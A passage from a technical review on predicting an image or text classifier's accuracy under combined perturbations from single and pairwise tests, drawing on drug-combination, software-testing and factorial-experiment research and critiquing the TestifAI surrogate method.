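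The formula can also fail badly for reasons other than noise. Zimmer, Tendler and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of drug cocktail effects when the number of measurements is limited*, measured how many cancer cells survived combinations of up to six chemotherapy drugs. In their lung cancer cells, each drug alone left between 68% and 82% of the cells alive, and all six together left 29%. From the single-drug and pair results, with survival of untreated cells set to 1, the log-scale formula predicts about 100% survival for all six. If the measurement errors are independent, the reported standard errors would typically put this prediction off by a factor of about 1.3, but it is off by a factor of 3.5. Most pairs killed fewer cells than independence predicts, and the formula adds up all 15 interactions as though none overlapped.

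Over all their combinations, the formula had an $R^2$ of −12.1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The product of the single-drug results, with no pair data at all, scored 0.29. Zimmer and colleagues therefore propose a formula that uses only the pairs:

$$\hat r = \Big(\prod_{i<j} r_{ij}\Big)^{1/(k-1)}$$

On the log scale, this keeps the single effects and divides every pairwise interaction by $k-1$. It predicts 25% survival for the six drugs and has an $R^2$ of 0.54 overall. It is also much less sensitive to noise than the log-scale formula. If all measurements have the same independent relative error, its prediction for three drugs has 0.9 times that error, compared with 2.4 times for the log-scale formula. Zimmer and colleagues chose the exponent after comparing many values on this and other data, so 0.54 is probably a little optimistic.

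Shrinking the interactions doesn't always improve the prediction. In the threshold example, the actual value for three perturbations is 0.159. The pairs-only formula, applied to scores relative to clean accuracy, predicts 0.358, which is much further off than the log-scale formula's 0.205. Interactions in that example get stronger as perturbations accumulate, while in the drug data they overlap. We can't tell from the pair results alone which will happen.

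Another competing method, the *Isserlis formula*, starts from the product of the single scores. For a triple, it then adds each pair's deviation from independence, multiplied by the remaining single score. It also predicted the six-drug data poorly, with an $R^2$ of −0.79, and it predicts 0.044 in the threshold example.

### Testing the pairs for independence

If the pairs show no interactions, a tester might hope to skip these formulas and multiply the single scores. Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test for deciding when this is safe. For each tested configuration $\sigma$ in a set $S$, let $r_\sigma$ be the score that independence predicts and $\hat r_\sigma$ the score observed on $N$ inputs. The test statistic is

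$$\chi^2=\sum_{\sigma\in S}\frac{(\hat r_\sigma-r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}$$

Each term is the squared difference between observation and prediction, divided by the variance expected from random sampling. If the perturbations are independent, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $|S|$ degrees of freedom, one for each configuration.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 under blur and 0.8 under darkening, so the predicted score for the pair under independence is 0.72. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.014. An observed score of 0.69 contributes 4.5 to the statistic. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% cutoff for a single configuration, so the tester would reject independence. Three perturbations at five levels each give 75 pair configurations, and the cutoff for their combined statistic is 96.2.

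The test also needs enough inputs for the normal approximation to work. Arif and colleagues require $N$ to be more than nine times the predicted odds of success, $r_\sigma/(1-r_\sigma)$, and more than nine times the odds of failure, $(1-r_\sigma)/r_\sigma$. Equivalently, the range three standard errors either side of the predicted score must stay between 0 and 1. A predicted score of 0.72 requires 24 inputs, but 0.99 requires about 900 and 0.999 about 9,000.

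The predicted scores are themselves estimates, but the statistic is computed as if they were exact. If the tester uses separate inputs for each test, the gap in the example has nearly twice the assumed variance. The test of that one pair then rejects independence when it is true about 16% of the time, instead of 5%. Even if all the pairs were independent, the statistic for 75 similar pairs would average about 145, far above the cutoff.

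Reusing the same inputs causes the opposite error. Suppose clean accuracy is perfect, and the model classifies an image correctly under both perturbations combined exactly when it does so under each one separately. A sample of easy images then raises both the single scores and the pair score, and the true variance of the gap is only a fourteenth of the assumed variance. A real interaction of 2 points would be more than five times its true standard error but would add only about 2 to the statistic, so the test would usually fail to detect it. The terms for different pairs are also correlated, so their sum no longer follows the stated distribution.

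Resampling deals with both problems. The tester draws inputs at random with replacement, recalculates all the scores on the new sample, and repeats this many times to see how much the gap varies. Zimmer and colleagues resample repeated laboratory measurements in this way to get a confidence interval for each drug interaction.

The prediction should also be the relative product, not the raw product that Arif and colleagues use. On their traffic-sign benchmark, the raw product for two perturbations that have no effect would be 12 standard errors below the observed score, so the test would wrongly reject independence.

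Failing to reject independence does not establish it, even with a corrected test. If the true pair score is 2% lower than predicted, a test of that pair on 1,000 inputs will detect the gap about one time in six. But if all 15 pairs among six perturbations are 2% too low, the log-scale formula puts the six-way score 26% below the product of the single scores. Combining many pairs in one test makes a general deviation easier to detect but can hide an isolated one. If only one of 75 pairs deviates, it would typically have to be off by more than 6 points to push the total over the cutoff. It is better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and rely on independence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

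### Independent pairs with a dependent triple

Arif and colleagues write that if blur, scale and contrast are independent in every pairing, the triple is "likely independent as well under realistic scenarios". They give no argument for "likely", and it is easy to construct a case where the inference fails completely.

A model might be able to recognise a stop sign from any one of three cues: its colour, its shape or the word on it. One perturbation removes the colour, another hides the outline and a third makes the word unreadable. The model scores 1 under any one or two of these perturbations, because at least one cue remains, but it scores 0 under all three.

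Every pair here matches the independence prediction exactly. The chi-squared statistic can't be calculated, because the predicted score is 1 and so the variance it divides by is zero. Changing the scale doesn't help. If the clean, single and pair scores are all 0.99, the pair-based prediction on any scale $g$ is $3g(0.99)-3g(0.99)+g(0.99)$, which converts back to 0.99. The entire effect is in the third-order term, and tests of one or two perturbations give no information about that term.

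With $k$ interchangeable cues and one perturbation for each, the model scores 1 at every order up to $k-1$ and 0 at order $k$. So whatever order the tester stops at, some model will pass every test and fail at the next order. More generally, a model that needs any $m$ of its $k$ cues has $k-m$ to spare. A model with one spare cue fails the pair tests, but a model with two or more passes them all. A robot with several cameras can have this kind of redundancy when each perturbation masks one camera.

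The threshold example also contains inputs that survive every pair of perturbations and fail under three. But its inputs start with different margins, so some fail under one perturbation and more fail under two, and the tester can extrapolate this trend to get some warning of the failures under three. In the stop-sign example, every input has the same amount of redundancy, so they all fail at the same number of perturbations. A model's accuracy would be easier to predict if its inputs varied in redundancy.

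The prediction can also be too low. Suppose a quarter of the images survive everything, and the rest divide equally into images that survive only blur, only noise and only darkening. Accuracy is 0.5 under each perturbation alone and 0.25 under each pair, as independence predicts. For all three together, independence predicts 0.125, but the true accuracy is 0.25.

The stop-sign example also affects how to interpret evidence that pairwise effects dominate. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 experiments that combined mutations in proteins. Single and pairwise terms, together with a curve for the upper and lower limits of measurement, explained a median of 96% of the variance, and never less than 92%. Dupic and colleagues object to using such a curve when the measured quantity is already a free energy, because there is then no biochemical reason to expect one. This objection is weaker for robustness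 scores, because accuracy always has an upper and a lower limit.

But Park and colleagues had measured at least 40% of the possible variants in every experiment, including ones with many mutations, and they averaged each effect over all the measured variants. A high share of variance explained by pairs therefore doesn't mean that pair tests would have been enough to predict the rest. In the stop-sign example, the same kind of analysis applied to all eight results would attribute 6/7 of the variance to single and pairwise terms, because the one failure lowers the average for every perturbation and every pair. A tester with only the seven low-order results would still predict a score of 1 for the triple.

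### What the pairs guarantee

Some limits on the triple don't depend on any formula. Suppose that adding a perturbation never rescues an input, so an input that fails under blur and noise also fails under blur, noise and darkening. Every input that survives all three must then survive each pair, and the triple can't score higher than the worst pair:

$$r_{abc}\le\min(r_{ab},r_{ac},r_{bc})$$

For the three perturbations that ruin the same half of the images, this would lower the predicted score from 1 to the true score of 0.5.

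A tester who has kept the result for each input can often lower the cap further by counting the inputs that are correct in all three pair tests. The scores alone don't determine this count. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard bounds: if $a$ and $b$ of $n$ inputs are correct in two tests, then at least $\max(0,a+b-n)$ and at most $\min(a,b)$ are correct in both. By the same reasoning, if three pair tests each score 0.8, the fraction of inputs correct in all three could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

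There is no similar lower bound. In the stop-sign example, all pairs score 1 and the triple scores 0, even though adding a perturbation never turns a failure into a success. To get a lower bound, the tester has to assume that every input that fails under all three perturbations also fails under at least one pair. The triple then scores at least $r_{ab}+r_{ac}+r_{bc}-2$, or 0.85 if each pair scores 0.95. But this assumption rules out failures that occur only when all three are combined, which pair tests can't detect.

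Zimmer and colleagues found a possible case of such a third-order effect. Each pair of the drugs camptothecin, cisplatin and nocodazole left between 66% and 72% of the lung cancer cells alive, more than independence predicts. All three together left 31% alive, less than independence predicts, whereas the log-scale formula predicts 69%.

Even the upper limit does not hold if adding a perturbation can rescue inputs that the others ruined. Darkening and overexposure could each ruin a blurred image but cancel out when combined, so accuracy would be higher under all three perturbations than under blur plus only one of the others. These rescues are one source of compensated successes. Similarly, in the drug data, carboplatin and nocodazole together left 41% of the lung cancer cells alive, and adding camptothecin, which kills cells on its own, raised survival to 53%.

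## Whether low-order effects dominate in software, industrial experiments and drug combinations

Tests of pairs can predict the effects of larger combinations only if those effects come mostly from single factors and pairs. Researchers in software testing, industrial engineering and pharmacology have checked whether this is true in their own data.

### How many conditions trigger a software fault

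Some software faults appear only when several conditions hold at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. The fault requires both settings, so a tester who changes one at a time could miss it.

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger the fault. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 faults, and the most complex required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure required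 more than six.

In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pair tests found over 80% of the bugs of two types but only about half of those in the program's engine and interface. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, uses the term *interaction rule* for the general pattern that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors because testing only pairs misses too many failures. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

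These records also omit faults that nobody has found. A fault that needs eight particular settings could stay in a program for years without those settings ever occurring together.

### Covering arrays

If no fault takes more than $t$ conditions, a covering array that includes every combination of $t$ settings will trigger every fault. It needs few tests because each test contains many combinations. For three perturbations that are either present or absent, four tests cover every pair of settings:

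| Test | Blur | Noise | Darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | absent | absent |
| 2 | present | present | absent |
| 3 | present | absent | present |
| 4 | absent | present | present |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations. The savings are much larger with more factors. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, giving 10²⁰ configurations. One tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests. About 20,000 tests may be enough to cover all 48,450,000 combinations of four values.

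The four tests in the table never apply all three perturbations together, so they miss any fault that occurs only when all three are combined. The stop-sign classifier from the previous section, which fails only when it loses colour, shape and wording at once, would pass every test.

A covering array also gives too little information to predict scores. Suppose a model scores 0.95 in test 1 and 0.76 in each of the others. Each perturbation alone might lower accuracy to 0.85 and act independently of the others, or each might be harmless alone and do damage only in combination. The log-scale formula predicts 0.68 for all three perturbations in the first case and 0.49 in the second. The tester can't tell which prediction to use because the array never tests a perturbation alone.

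"Pairwise testing" in software also differs from testing perturbations two at a time, because a typical test in a covering array for 20 perturbations switches on about half of them. This is an efficient way to find software faults, which usually appear whenever their conditions hold, whatever the other settings are. But a model under ten perturbations may have almost no accuracy left, and we can then learn little from its score about any particular pair.

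Accuracy also differs from a software fault in that each input can fail at a different point. The closest equivalent to the number of conditions needed to trigger a fault is the smallest number of perturbations that makes a given input fail. In the earlier threshold example, where each perturbation lowers every input's margin by the same amount, 84% of inputs fail under three perturbations, and 41% of those failures need all three. Among the medical devices, only three of 109 faults needed more than two conditions.

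High-order failures also matter more to a model's average score than to software's overall failure rate. A software fault that needs six particular values, out of ten possible values each, affects one configuration in a million, so it could be disastrous but hardly changes the overall failure rate. With ten perturbations at five levels each, nearly all configurations have order three or more, so a mistaken assumption about high orders affects almost the whole average.

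### Industrial experiments

Industrial experiments are closer to robustness testing because they usually measure a graded outcome, such as the strength of a material. In a *factorial experiment*, engineers vary several factors together, often with two settings for each. This lets them estimate the effect of each factor and each interaction, averaged over the settings of the other factors.

Engineers who plan these experiments rely on three regularities. *Effect sparsity* means that only a few of the possible effects are large. *Hierarchy* means that single-factor effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way interactions. *Heredity* means that an interaction is more likely to be large if its factors have large effects of their own. Researchers have examined all three in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments.

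These regularities let engineers test only a fraction of the possible combinations, such as the four in the table above. If the interactions are negligible, comparing the two tests with blur to the two without it gives the effect of blur. With the scores of 0.95 and 0.76, the estimate is about 10 points of damage from each perturbation alone. This is right if the perturbations act independently, but not if each is harmless alone and only pairs do damage.

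Three-way interactions can matter collectively even if only a small share of them are large, because there can be many more of them than two-way interactions. Ten factors have 45 two-way and 120 three-way interactions. If 10% of the two-way and 5% of the three-way interactions were large, there would be four or five large two-way interactions and six large three-way ones.

The stop-sign classifier does not follow the hierarchy at all. A full factorial experiment on it would find three single effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, all 25 points in size. Engineers are less likely to encounter such cases when they vary a working process over a narrow range, because a smooth response is nearly a straight line there. This is less reliable in robustness tests, which often include perturbations strong enough to destroy most of a model's accuracy.

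### Predicting drug combinations from pairs

Drug experiments provide the most direct tests of whether the effects of pairs predict the effects of larger combinations. Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, measured how fast bacteria grew under one, two, three and four drugs. They predicted growth under three or four drugs with the Isserlis formula, which corrects the product of the single-drug results for each pair's deviation from independence.

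One of their examples shows how much the choice of formula matters. As a fraction of normal growth, *E. coli* grew at 0.58 under chloramphenicol, 0.47 under ofloxacin and 0.39 under trimethoprim. Chloramphenicol with ofloxacin gave 0.53, chloramphenicol with trimethoprim gave 0.16, and ofloxacin with trimethoprim stopped growth almost entirely, at less than 0.01. The formulas from the previous sections give these predictions for all three drugs:

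| Method | Predicted growth |
|---|---|
| Product of the single results | 0.11 |
| Isserlis formula | about 0.07 |
| Pairs-only formula | below 0.03 |
| Log-scale formula | below 0.01 |
| Measured growth | 0.11 |

The product of the single-drug results is accurate in this case only because its errors on the pairs happen to cancel. The log-scale and pairs-only formulas fail because they multiply the pair results, so one result near zero pulls the prediction towards zero. Adding chloramphenicol to the other two drugs raised growth from less than 1% to 11%. A tester who assumed that another drug can never help the bacteria would have ruled this out.

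Wood and colleagues measured three- and four-drug combinations across a range of doses. Over all these combinations, the pair-based predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.90, compared with 0.33 for predictions that assumed the drugs act independently. In a further set of experiments on 93 different three-drug combinations, the values were 0.95 and 0.29.

The Isserlis formula did less well on cancer drugs. Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs*, treated lung cancer cells with three chemotherapy drugs at eight doses each. The Isserlis formula had an $R^2$ of 0.6. The log-scale formula did poorly, and it did even worse in the six-drug experiment by Zimmer and colleagues described earlier.

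For the three-drug data, they proposed a *dose model*, in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others:

$$D_i^{\text{eff}} = D_i\prod_{j\ne i}\left(1+a_{ij}\frac{x_j}{1+x_j}\right)^{-1},\qquad x_j=\frac{D_j^{\text{eff}}}{D_{0j}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the actual dose of drug $i$, and $D_{0j}$ is the dose at which drug $j$ alone has half its full effect. Drug $j$ weakens drug $i$ when $a_{ij}$ is positive and strengthens it when $a_{ij}$ is negative. If $a_{ij}=1$ and drug $j$ has an effective dose of $D_{0j}$, drug $i$ acts as though its dose were a third lower. To predict a combination's effect, the researchers look up the effect each drug has alone at its effective dose and multiply these effects.

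The dose model had an $R^2$ of 0.82 on the three cancer drugs. It needs about ten measurements of each pair at different doses, and fitting a smooth curve through them averages out some of the noise. When Zimmer and colleagues applied the Isserlis formula to the same smoothed values, its $R^2$ rose from 0.6 to 0.7. About half of the dose model's improvement over the formula therefore came from reducing noise, and the rest from a better rule for combining the drugs.

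Katzir, Cokol and colleagues tested the dose model on much larger combinations in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* (2019). They measured ten antibiotics and all 45 pairs, then predicted the growth of *E. coli* under 115 combinations of three to ten drugs. The $R^2$ was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on the number of drugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.85 for the independence model. The typical prediction error was 0.077 of normal growth, about the same as the difference between repeated measurements of the same combination.

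This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that tests of pairs can predict the effects of very large combinations, but the experiment's design made prediction easier. For a combination of $M$ drugs, Katzir and colleagues diluted each drug by a factor of $M$. In the ten-drug tests, each drug was given at no more than a tenth of its top dose, or roughly a fifth of the dose that halves growth. The equivalent for an image classifier would be ten very mild corruptions rather than ten at full severity.

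### Why another group found many higher-order interactions

Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They tested combinations of up to five drugs from a set of eight, including 1,512 three-drug, 5,670 four-drug and 13,608 five-drug combinations. *Emergent interactions*, which are effects that the smaller combinations do not explain, became more common as the number of drugs increased.

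For three drugs, Tekin and colleagues define the emergent interaction as measured growth minus the growth predicted by Isserlis's formula. Wood and colleagues used the same formula, so the choice of formula can't explain why the two groups disagree about triples. But their doses and measures of error were very different.

Tekin and colleagues used doses that each reduced growth by only 1%, 5% or 10%, rescaled the interaction values to a range of roughly −1 to 1, and counted values beyond ±0.5 as interactions. Suppose three drugs each leave 90% of normal growth and act independently in pairs. The predicted growth under all three is then 0.729 of normal. If +1 on the scale means that the third drug has no effect, it corresponds to a growth of 0.81, and any result above 0.77 counts as an interaction, though that is only four percentage points above the prediction. In the examples that Wood and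 colleagues plotted, predictions from pairs were off by up to five percentage points, and they considered this a success.

Noise may also contribute to the increase. The formula for an emergent interaction uses 3 measurements for two drugs, 7 for three drugs and 31 for five. If growth is close to its drug-free level and all measurements have equal, independent errors, the error in the interaction is 1.7 times the error of one measurement for two drugs and 5.6 times for five. Tekin and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating every experiment at least three times and using median growth values, but they kept the same cutoff regardless of the number of drugs.

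The disagreement with Katzir and colleagues involves the choice of formula. They point out that an emergent interaction is whatever a given formula fails to predict, so a better formula leaves fewer of them. Tekin and colleagues had already discussed earlier formulas, including the dose model, and argued that predicting triples from weighted mixtures of pairs does not explain emergent interactions away. Both points are reasonable because they concern different questions. In the threshold example, the Isserlis formula's prediction for three perturbations is 11 points too low, while adding effects on the probit scale gives the exact score. A tester who needs only the score can use the probit rule and ignore the emergent interaction found with the Isserlis formula.

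Pair measurements may not show which formula to use for larger combinations. *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations* (Russ and Kishony, 2018) compared Bliss independence with Loewe additivity, which treats a second drug as an extra dose of the first. On 45 pairs of antibiotics, the two rules were about equally accurate. As more drugs were combined, up to ten, Bliss remained accurate on average, while Loewe became steadily less accurate. The total dose needed to halve growth rose with roughly the square root of the number of drugs, so nine drugs needed about three times as much in total as one, whereas Loewe predicts no change.

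Rules with the same name can also differ. Russ and Kishony's version of Bliss adds the reductions in growth rate, while Katzir and colleagues multiply the fractions of growth that remain. For ten drugs that each reduce growth by 8%, adding predicts 20% of normal growth and multiplying predicts 43%. The measures of accuracy differ too. Russ and Kishony report an average error, which can be near zero when large errors cancel, but those errors still lower $R^2$.

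A tester who would accept an error of a few points should give more weight to the results of Wood and Katzir than to those of Tekin. Small interactions matter more to a tester looking for the rare inputs on which a combination fails.

### Applying these methods to trained models

Software researchers have applied covering arrays to neural networks. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested networks that predict a car's steering angle, using images generated by applying combinations of basic transformations. They evaluated the approach further in *Evaluation of T Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*. NIST points out that a common measure of conventional testing, the share of the program's code that the tests run, does not apply to neural networks. This is one reason to cover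 combinations of inputs.

A steering angle is a continuous number, so the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Suppose three image changes each add 2 degrees of error. If the limit is 1 degree, any one of the changes causes a failure. If the limit is 3 degrees, it takes two changes, and if it is 5 degrees, it takes all three. The number of factors behind a failure therefore depends partly on the limit the tester chooses, so the interaction rule from ordinary software may not hold for the same network under a different limit.

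NIST also cites an experiment on automated driving systems by Klück and colleagues (2023), in which tests covering all combinations of three factors found every type of fault on their list. This supports using covering arrays to search for failures. But one failing test is enough to find a type of fault, so the result does not show how often each fault occurs.

The drug methods are a better model for predicting accuracy, since growth and accuracy both change gradually. Severity can take the place of dose, and testing each pair at several severity levels would allow the same smoothing of noise in the results. Effective dose also has an equivalent, since blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise and so lowers its severity. Wood and colleagues warn that pair results for one bacterial strain can't in general predict the response of another. Testers should likewise expect to repeat the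 pair tests when they retrain or replace a model.

But the dose model relies on the effect rising smoothly with dose, and some image corruptions, such as the glass blur described earlier, do not behave this way. The model also has no term for the order in which a tester applies the corruptions.

There is also no general reason to expect pairwise effects to dominate in a trained model. Wood (2016), in *Pairwise interactions and the battle against combinatorics in multidrug therapies*, explains that they dominate in a thin gas because three molecules rarely collide at once. Drugs act indirectly, through the network of processes that controls a cell's growth, and Wood calls their pairwise behaviour an open theoretical question. The argument from rare collisions does not apply to image perturbations either, because they all pass through the same neural network. Testers therefore need to measure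 at least some higher-order combinations on the model itself, as Katzir and colleagues did with their 115 drug combinations.

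## A predictor trained on single and pairwise tests

Arif and colleagues made this kind of measurement on AI models. Their system, TestifAI, runs every test of one or two perturbations and uses the results to train a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that needs little compute and predicts the results of the remaining tests. To check the predictions, they also ran the tests of three or more perturbations on five AI models.

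### How TestifAI works

The user first chooses the perturbations and their severity levels. With three perturbations, we can picture the 216 configurations as a six-by-six-by-six cube with the clean case in one corner. The 91 configurations with at least one perturbation absent form the three faces that meet at that corner. TestifAI has to predict the model's accuracy on the other 125.

Arif and colleagues call this *partial model tomography*, after the scans that reconstruct the inside of a body from many X-ray measurements. The name is a little misleading, because X-rays pass through the interior of the body, whereas a test of two perturbations leaves the third at level 0 and so measures only a face of the cube.

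TestifAI runs each low-order test in batches of 100 inputs and stops early if the results seem to have settled. If $h_i$ is the accuracy on batch $i$, the test ends when the last three changes are all smaller than 0.005:

$$\max_{i-2\le j\le i}\,|h_j-h_{j-1}|<0.005$$

Accuracy on 100 inputs changes in steps of 0.01, so a change below 0.005 means no change. As published, the rule therefore ends a test only when four batches in a row have the same number of correct answers. This happens about one time in 26 when the true accuracy is 99%, and about one time in 3,700 when it is 60%, so the rule saves work mainly when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

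Each model run then becomes a training example with the severity levels and an outcome, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. If the model misreads a traffic sign at darkening 2 and compression error 4, with no blur, the levels are (2, 4, 0) and the outcome is 0. The example doesn't include the image, so the surrogate can estimate how often the model is right but not which images it gets right.

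The surrogate is a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts configurations into groups called *leaves* using a series of conditions, such as whether blur is above level 2. The tree's prediction for a configuration is the fraction of correct answers among the training examples in its leaf.

Once TestifAI has trained the forest, the user can ask for the average score of any region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1". With three perturbations, this query selects 111 of the 216 configurations. TestifAI averages their scores, using measured scores where it has them and predicted scores elsewhere.

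### The five benchmarks

Arif and colleagues tested one publicly available model on each of five tasks. The experiments with three perturbations used the first three in each row of the table, and the experiments with four used them all.

| Task | Model | Inputs | Clean accuracy | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
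| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | 10,000 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in driving scenes (Roboflow) | YOLOv11s | 1,000 | 82.2% | translation, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | CNN-SE | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, compression error, Gaussian blur, exposure |
| Pairs of questions (QQP) | RoBERTa | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation |

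In the last task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the severity level is the number of edits, from one to five. For the other tasks, the levels come from existing image benchmarks or from ranges of settings, such as how far to shift the picture.

### Accuracy and cost

Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error of less than 7%. To measure errors on regions, they divided the cube into eight blocks of 27 configurations, according to whether each perturbation was at levels 0 to 2 or 3 to 5. They also used four nested regions, ranging from the eight configurations with every level at 0 or 1 to all 216.

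The block with every perturbation at level 3 or above is the hardest test, because it contains only third-order configurations, none of which were in the forest's training data. The largest error on this block was 0.109, or about 11 percentage points, so the 7% figure is not a limit for every region. Arif and colleagues don't explain what they averaged to get that figure.

On individual configurations, more than 90% of the errors were within 0.1. For CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, every error was within 0.05.

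The main saving in cost comes from skipping the 125 third-order tests, which reduces the number of model runs by 58%. Early stopping saves more on four of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs for all 216 configurations | Low-order tests only | With early stopping | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 600,000 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 845,000 | 62% |
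| Driving scenes | 216,000 | 90,000 | 58,000 | 73% |
| Traffic signs | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 458,000 | 83% |
| Question pairs | 108,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 58% |

The counts for question pairs correspond to 500 inputs, although the benchmark description gives 1,000. The number of runs is a reasonable measure of total time, since every run needs one altered input. For the digits, altering an image took 77 times as long as classifying it, so skipping a test mostly saves image-processing time. For CIFAR-10, running the model took over 90% of the time.

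With four perturbations, the low-order tests are only 171 of the 1,296 configurations, so skipping the rest saves 87% even without early stopping.

### Which benchmarks were harder

The forest's regional predictions had low errors for driving scenes, CIFAR-10 and question pairs. Errors were higher and more variable for digits and traffic signs. In a separate experiment with training sets of different sizes, errors were again lower for driving scenes and question pairs than for digits, and also lower than for CIFAR-10.

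More test images did not improve the predictions. The digits and traffic signs had at least ten times as many inputs as the driving scenes. Arif and colleagues conclude that prediction quality depends on how consistently a model responds to combined perturbations. They write that the combined effect on accuracy becomes harder to predict as the perturbations grow more complex and more severe.

This is plausible, but a benchmark can also be easy to predict because its perturbations have little effect on accuracy. Arif and colleagues mention that some combinations may have little or no effect, and the question pairs seem to be such a case. The scale for accuracy losses in their plots ends at 0.3 for this task, compared with 0.9 or 1.0 for the image tasks. A model that chooses between two answers also gets about half of them right by guessing, so its accuracy can't fall very far. A small prediction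 error on the question pairs is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the same error on traffic signs.

### Low-order tests compared with random ones

A tester who can run only 91 tests could instead pick them at random from the whole cube, which would include some third-order configurations. Arif and colleagues compared the two strategies by training the forest on 10% of the configurations, then 20%, and so on, chosen either at random or in order from singles to pairs to higher orders. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the mean squared error on the remaining configurations.

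The low-order tests gave lower errors than random selection in both the 216- and 1,296-configuration spaces. On most benchmarks, 20% to 30% of the configurations were enough for good predictions. Random selection needed more tests, and its results varied more between repetitions.

However, the two versions were evaluated on different configurations, because each predicted the ones left out of its training set. After 91 low-order tests, only third-order configurations remain, whereas after 91 random tests, about 53 of the remaining 125 are of order two or less. Scores at higher orders were lower and more spread out, which should make them harder to predict, so this difference probably worked against the low-order strategy. Its advantage may be larger than the published comparison suggests.

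Errors were lower with four perturbations than with three. Arif and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since 10% of the larger space is about 130 tests and 10% of the smaller one is 21. When the forest was trained on all singles and pairs, its average error was comparable for three and four perturbations, even though those tests make up a much smaller share of the larger space. Nobody can check ten perturbations this way, because that would require running every configuration.

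### Problems with the evaluation

The per-configuration errors cover all 216 configurations, including the ones the forest was trained on. If more than 90% of the errors are within 0.1, at least 195 are. Up to 91 of those may be for training configurations, so at least 104 of the 125 third-order configurations, or 83%, have errors within 0.1. This assumes that the 90% applies to each benchmark separately. If it applies to all five together, the large errors could be concentrated in the two hardest benchmarks and affect up to 43% of their third-order configurations.

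Regional averages have the same problem. If the forest reproduces the measured scores exactly and overestimates the third-order scores by 12 points on average, the error over the whole cube is only 7 points. Even in the block with no measured configurations, an average error of 11 points can include much larger errors on some of the 27 configurations.

Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by comparing its predictions with real third-order results. A tester who uses TestifAI to avoid third-order tests has no such results and must rely on the published settings, which may not suit a new model. Tuning on third-order results may also have made the reported third-order errors too low, though probably not by much, because they adjusted only a few settings.

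It is also unclear whether the forest's predictions tend to be too high or too low. Arif and colleagues define the error as the predicted score minus the true score, so predicting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 gives +0.1. But they describe a positive error as pessimistic, meaning the prediction is too low. Either the description or the formula has the sign reversed. The direction of the error matters for safety because a developer who relies on a prediction that is too high may release a model that fails more often than expected.

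Five benchmarks with one model each are a small sample. The three-perturbation experiments cover only five sets of perturbations, and Arif and colleagues don't report how the errors change when a different model is tested on the same set. They acknowledge that TestifAI may be wrong when combining three or more perturbations has effects that tests of pairs don't reveal, and that they have no automatic way to detect such cases, though running some tests with three perturbations helps.

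### What the forest can predict

A random forest can't continue a downward trend beyond its training data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, show why. For any new case $X_0$, the forest's prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes $Y_i$ in its training data:

$$\hat Y(X_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(X_0)\,Y_i,\qquad w_i(X_0)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(X_0)=1$$

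The prediction must therefore lie between the smallest and the largest training outcome. One of their examples is corn in Iowa, where yields have risen over the years with better seed and technology. A forest trained on past harvests cannot predict a yield higher than any in its training data.

TestifAI's training outcomes are zeros and ones, so this limit alone allows any score from 0 to 1. But all runs of one configuration have the same severity levels, so they always end up in the same leaf. This makes the forest's prediction a weighted average of measured low-order scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

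The published settings appear to restrict the forest much further. The trees in a random forest usually vary because each is trained on a random resample of the data and considers only some of the features at each split. Arif and colleagues turned off both sources of variety. According to the documentation for *RandomForestClassifier* in scikit-learn, the library they used, trees built this way can differ only where several splits are equally good. The 100 trees are therefore nearly identical.

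Arif and colleagues do not list a limit on tree depth, and scikit-learn's default is no limit. If they kept the default, each tree keeps splitting until all configurations in each leaf have the same score. What follows is an inference from these settings, not something they report.

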